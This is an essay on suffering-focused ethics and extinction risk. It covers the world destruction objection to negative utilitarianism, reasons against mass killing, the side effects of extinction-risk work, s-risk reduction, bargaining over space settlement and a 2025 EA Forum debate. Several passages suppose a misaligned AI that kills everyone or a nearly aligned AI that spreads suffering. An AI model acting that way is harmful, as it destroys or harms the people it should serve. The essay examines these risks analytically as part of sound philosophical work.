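Critics often doubt that supporters of suffering-focused ethics can consistently oppose killing everyone. They usually target negative utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in less total suffering. Since a world without sentient beings contains no suffering, the theory seems to imply that a person who could kill everyone painlessly ought to do it, and the critics take this as proof that the theory is false. Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in Swedish in 1955, against his own view that some evils cannot be outweighed by any good. R. N. Smart published an English version three years later, and philosophers have repeated it ever since.

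Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replied that the objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally. Suppose everyone alive has a total well-being of 100, and someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with beings whose total is 101. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even if the first population lived in a paradise without any suffering, or if the second had 301 units of happiness and 200 of suffering. A negative utilitarian would condemn either replacement if it added suffering. Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism partly because of such cases. Knutsson finds that the literature has barely mentioned them since, while the version of the objection aimed at negative utilitarianism remains popular.

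Traditional utilitarianism also recommends destruction without replacement if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. The objection therefore applies to anyone who accepts claim B, that survival lowers expected value, and judges acts only by their results. Giving suffering extra weight makes claim B easier to accept, but the exclusive focus on results is what makes the claim a reason to kill.

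A traditional utilitarian might answer that their theory implies killing everyone would be right in fewer situations. Knutsson says that this is too unclear unless someone explains how to count possible situations. The answer is stronger than he allows, because negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone even in a paradise where one person will briefly feel a mild pain, while traditional utilitarianism implies this only if something better could replace the paradise. But both theories still imply that an atrocity would be right in some imaginable case, which is enough for his comparison.

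Knutsson goes further and suggests that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. He cites people who put down a badly injured animal and police officers who shoot someone about to commit murder. These examples give little support to killing everyone. People put down the animal for its own sake, and the would-be murderer is the source of the danger. Most people are not in agony and threaten nobody, and their deaths would mostly prevent suffering in others. Knutsson's more modest conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, but it isn't a defense of negative utilitarianism, because a reader who finds both implications monstrous can reject both theories.

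### Whether the reasons are principled or strategic

Tomasik's arguments about power and reputation are strategic. They show that hostility would be a poor way to reduce suffering, but they would be much weaker if other people could not retaliate or would never find out. Knutsson mentions another strategic argument, which relies on a decision theory that treats one's own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. On this theory, someone who tramples on other people's values should expect more agents to trample on their own. This argument would apply even if nobody found out, but it is still about getting better results.

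Utilitarians often reply that a good person wouldn't calculate in such a case, because people usually bring about better results by training themselves to keep their promises and never commit murder than by weighing up every act. Philosophers call this indirect utilitarianism. Knutsson thinks it doesn't answer the objection, because it keeps the utilitarian test of what is right. If killing everyone had the best results, it would still be the right act, even though well-trained people would refuse to do it. The most useful habits might also differ from person to person, so the theory can't guarantee that everyone should have the same inhibition against murder.

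A principled reason against causing extinction is that the people who would die have lives and plans of their own, and killing them would wrong them whether or not it made the future better overall. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view can accept this because, as Mogensen points out, a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself settle what people should do. They can believe that an empty universe would contain less evil than ours and still believe that nobody may bring it about by force.

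In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) builds a similar restraint into negative utilitarianism. He replaces the aim of minimizing suffering with that of reducing the frustration of two needs: not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. When meeting these needs for some would frustrate them for others, he defers the case to a fuller ethical analysis. Killing people who want to live would override their autonomy, so the revised theory doesn't automatically require it. But the theory doesn't automatically forbid it either, so people's protection depends on what the fuller analysis concludes.

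Strategic reasons against mass murder are still useful because they can persuade someone who accepts no absolute prohibitions. But they are weak on their own, because a person who refuses to commit mass murder only because it would backfire could lose that reason if circumstances changed.

The principled prohibition rules out violence and sabotage, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for disaster shelters. It also permits open disagreement. A participant in the 2025 debate pointed out that persuading others to stop work you think is harmful doesn't seem to break any important norm. Tomasik's reasoning would still favor bargaining over campaigning, because a public campaign against other people's most cherished project invites them to campaign against yours.

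### What else the work on extinction risk does

Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a button that reduces extinction risk and does nothing else. The sign of Vs − Ve would settle whether to press it. No real project has only that effect, since measures against nuclear war or pandemics mostly prevent disasters that humanity would survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz define a global catastrophe as one that kills hundreds of millions of people and causes society to collapse, and they consider it far more likely than extinction from the same causes.

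Such a catastrophe could do lasting harm in two ways. Survivors competing for scarce resources might rush to build advanced AI before their rivals, with little care for safety. They might also turn against open societies and concern for outsiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely here on Nick Beckstead, who argues that the present is an unusually promising period of social progress by historical standards. Nobody understands the causes of this progress well enough to be confident that it would resume after an interruption. Paul Christiano disagrees. He thinks a civilization rebuilt after a collapse would recover most of its potential for good, because he expects any civilization that keeps reflecting on its values to reach good ones.

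Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing survivable catastrophes is about 50% of the benefit of preventing extinction. If a project does 100 units of good by preventing extinction, it does another 50 by preventing survivable catastrophes. For a pessimist, the first figure is negative. If the sizes stayed the same, the project would be worth −100 + 50, or −50, so the side effect would halve the harm without reversing it. But the sizes may differ, because someone who fears terrible futures may consider a small rise in their probability much worse than an optimist does. That strengthens the case for preventing survivable catastrophes. If the project averts ten of them for every extinction, it breaks even when each one averted reduces the chance of a terrible future by about 0.055 percentage points.

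Efforts to prevent war and pandemics may also teach countries to work together. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that treaties and shared monitoring lower tension, and that a calmer world would handle dangerous technology more carefully. They acknowledge that narrow work on a particular danger is often more neglected than broad work for peace and may reduce extinction risk more for the same money, but that its effect on coordination is smaller and less certain.

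DiGiovanni accepts that these side effects make work on extinction risk better than it would otherwise be, but he denies that they make it a good choice. Someone who mainly wants more international cooperation should promote cooperation, and someone who mainly fears survivable catastrophes should choose projects for their effect on those catastrophes. Longtermists often prioritize the dangers most likely to kill everyone instead. He adds that the most plausible ways to prevent s-risks also involve promoting cooperation, so this side effect gives extinction work no clear advantage over them.

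He also notes that preventing lesser catastrophes has a drawback from a suffering-focused point of view, because a civilization that never collapses is somewhat more likely to colonize space. Someone who expects colonization to go badly must weigh that against the benefits of stability. On balance, he considers it promising to prevent the catastrophes that would most damage global cooperation. Tomasik has become more doubtful. In a comment that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he says that he no longer supports work on extinction risks other than advanced AI, because some of them seem fairly likely to cause complete extinction relative to their chance of causing only chaos and conflict. The higher the chance of extinction relative to chaos and conflict, the less the added stability from preventing a catastrophe can offset a pessimist's concern that prevention makes colonization more likely.

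Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that even on the most skeptical view they can construct, targeted work against extinction looks unexciting or neutral, though this is very uncertain. A skeptic can therefore leave such work to others but has little reason to oppose it.

### Why AI alignment is different

AI alignment is work to ensure that advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Lukas Gloor thinks that reducing extinction risk is generally unpromising for people who prioritize preventing the worst outcomes, but he makes an exception for alignment. An AI that killed everyone would probably colonize space itself, so preventing this kind of extinction mainly affects who colonizes space rather than whether it is colonized. A pessimist who opposes a pandemic treaty because it makes colonization more likely would therefore not have the same objection to alignment.

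Alignment work also differs in its side effects. A misaligned AI is more likely to cause extinction than to cause a catastrophe from which people recover, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't credit alignment work with preventing lesser disasters. Its value to a pessimist has to come from the difference between a future that people control and one that a misaligned AI controls. Someone who thinks, as DiGiovanni tentatively does, that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humanity has little reason to make an exception for alignment work.

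Partial success in giving an AI human values is also dangerous. An AI with goals unrelated to ours would create minds only when they were useful to it. One that had learned most but not all of what people value might fill space with conscious beings, because people want conscious life to flourish, but get wrong some detail on which the happiness of those beings depends. Because it would be acting on the things that matter to us, its mistakes could cause far more suffering than indifference would.

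Suppose an aligned AI would create a future worth +100, an indifferent one −5 and a nearly aligned one −1,000. At first the aligned and indifferent outcomes each have a 50% chance, so the expected value is +47.5. A research program then raises the chance of alignment to 60%, but part of the remaining 40% becomes a chance of near-alignment. The program raises the expected value only if that chance stays below about 1.06%. If the nearly aligned future is worth −10,000, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

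These numbers are made up, and nobody knows how likely such a near miss is or how bad it would be. The example shows why a person concerned about suffering should care which kind of alignment research they support, though it doesn't show that alignment research is harmful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention "worst-case" AI safety research, which aims to prevent the worst outcomes rather than reduce extinction risk. A system designed to shut down or do nothing when its goals are unclear would serve that aim, even if it didn't make complete success more likely.

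### Making surviving futures better

Tomasik would rather make a spacefaring future more humane than try to change how likely it is. This is easier to defend under uncertainty because it doesn't require deciding whether survival is good. Removing torture from a surviving future makes it better whether that future is worth +39 or −111 on average.

Reducing the chance of a terrible future can also bring large gains compared with raising the chance of survival. In the worked example, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving future has a 1% chance of being terrible. The table compares raising the chance of survival by one percentage point with cutting that 1% to 0.9% and raising the chance of a good future by the same amount.

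| | Terrible future worth −20,000 | Terrible future worth −5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise survival from 80% to 81% | −1.1 | +0.39 |
| Cut the chance of a terrible future from 1% to 0.9% | +16.1 | +4.1 |

The pessimist and the optimist disagree about adding a percentage point of survival (first row), but both prefer making terrible futures a tenth less likely (second row), which even the optimist values about ten times as much. This comparison leaves out how hard each change is to achieve. If the second were a hundred times harder than the first, the optimist should still choose survival.

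Several kinds of work could reduce suffering risk. Institutions could make it harder for cruel or vengeful people to gain unchecked power. Researchers could study why AI systems acting for different groups might fail to reach agreements, and how to keep their conflicts from turning into threats. DiGiovanni considers such failures a serious possibility. Concern for animals and digital minds could also lead people to protect them before anyone has a strong financial interest in mistreating them. Tomasik lists some decisions that will remain if colonization goes ahead, such as whether to spread wildlife and whether to run simulations or programs that suffer. Space can be settled without doing any of these things, so supporters of colonization don't need to insist on them.

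Groups that disagree about space settlement could therefore bargain. Suppose one group plans to spend $1 million promoting it and another plans to spend $1 million opposing it. If the campaigns would cancel out, both groups would do better to drop them and put the $2 million into a project both value, such as protection for digital minds. Tomasik suggests starting with deals of this kind. In a larger bargain, critics would accept expansion in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

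Economists call a change Kaldor–Hicks efficient if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Tomasik thinks that letting humanity continue and keep learning plausibly meets this test. But the test doesn't require that the compensation actually happen. The change would be a Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off, only if supporters of expansion actually made concessions to those who fear it. These concessions would be hard to enforce, because today's supporters can promise safeguards but can't bind whoever controls the first ships. Agreements that shape laws or the design of AI systems might last longer than promises between donors.

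Brauner and Grosse-Holz want extinction work to remain a key part of longtermists' efforts. They argue that this century has specific dangers and that there are fairly good ideas for reducing them. They also argue that preventing extinction has effects that last for millions of years, while better values may fade within a few generations. In a note, they make an important exception for the case where humanity soon becomes able to lock in its goals, perhaps through AI. Work on those goals would then be just as urgent, and its effects might last just as long.

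Efforts to improve the future can also go wrong, for instance if people who learn to care about digital minds decide to create as many as they can. Work that prevents agony without encouraging growth is safer for people who disagree about the value of happiness. But DiGiovanni's more recent argument that nobody can estimate total consequences applies to s-risk work as much as to anything else.

### The Existential Choices debate

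The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate on this choice from March 17 to 23, 2025 (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). Users voted on the statement that, "on the margin", work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better than work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no prior preference. "Our" covered all intelligent life originating on Earth, and the second option excluded any benefit from lowering the risk of extinction.

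In *Discussion Thread*, users placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the comments cover most of that range. One participant agreed fairly strongly, and another started at 29% agreement. A third, sympathetic to a form of negative utilitarianism, was one unit short of the strongest disagreement. Another had "genuinely no idea", which a different user called the most honest answer for an impartial altruist. People who comment on such a forum are not a representative sample, so their arguments are more informative than their positions.

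Many who agreed with the statement did so because they doubted that anyone can deliberately improve the distant future. One wrote that extinction may be the only thing whose effects will reliably last. A related worry was about imposing today's values on the future. A vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now, so it might be wiser to keep humanity alive and let others shape the future. A critic answered that if people's visions are so likely to be bad, the future they create may be bad too, in which case preserving it is no safer.

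Those who disagreed often said they expected less value from survival than other longtermists do. Some thought the future would be net negative, others thought it would probably be good but not reliably so, and a few held person-affecting views on which creating happy people has no value. The near-negative-utilitarian also argued that extinction prevention is less neglected than farmed animal advocacy. Rich and influential people already worry about extinction, while farmed animal advocacy receives less than $200 million a year worldwide. Another participant, without relying on pessimism about the future, argued that extinction prevention should eventually attract support from people who have never heard of longtermism. The US government values safety measures at around $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction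 in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Skeptics replied that officials designed the $10 million figure for far smaller decisions.

The definition of "our" caused the most confusion. The organizers' wording did not count it as extinction if AI systems killed every human but continued to exist, because intelligent life from Earth would have survived. One participant therefore classed nearly all work on AI risk as improving futures in which "we" survive, and voted against the statement while believing that AI risk deserved the most attention. The participant who agreed fairly strongly found the definition so far from ordinary usage that they ignored it. So two people who wanted to spend the next dollar on alignment could have voted on opposite sides.
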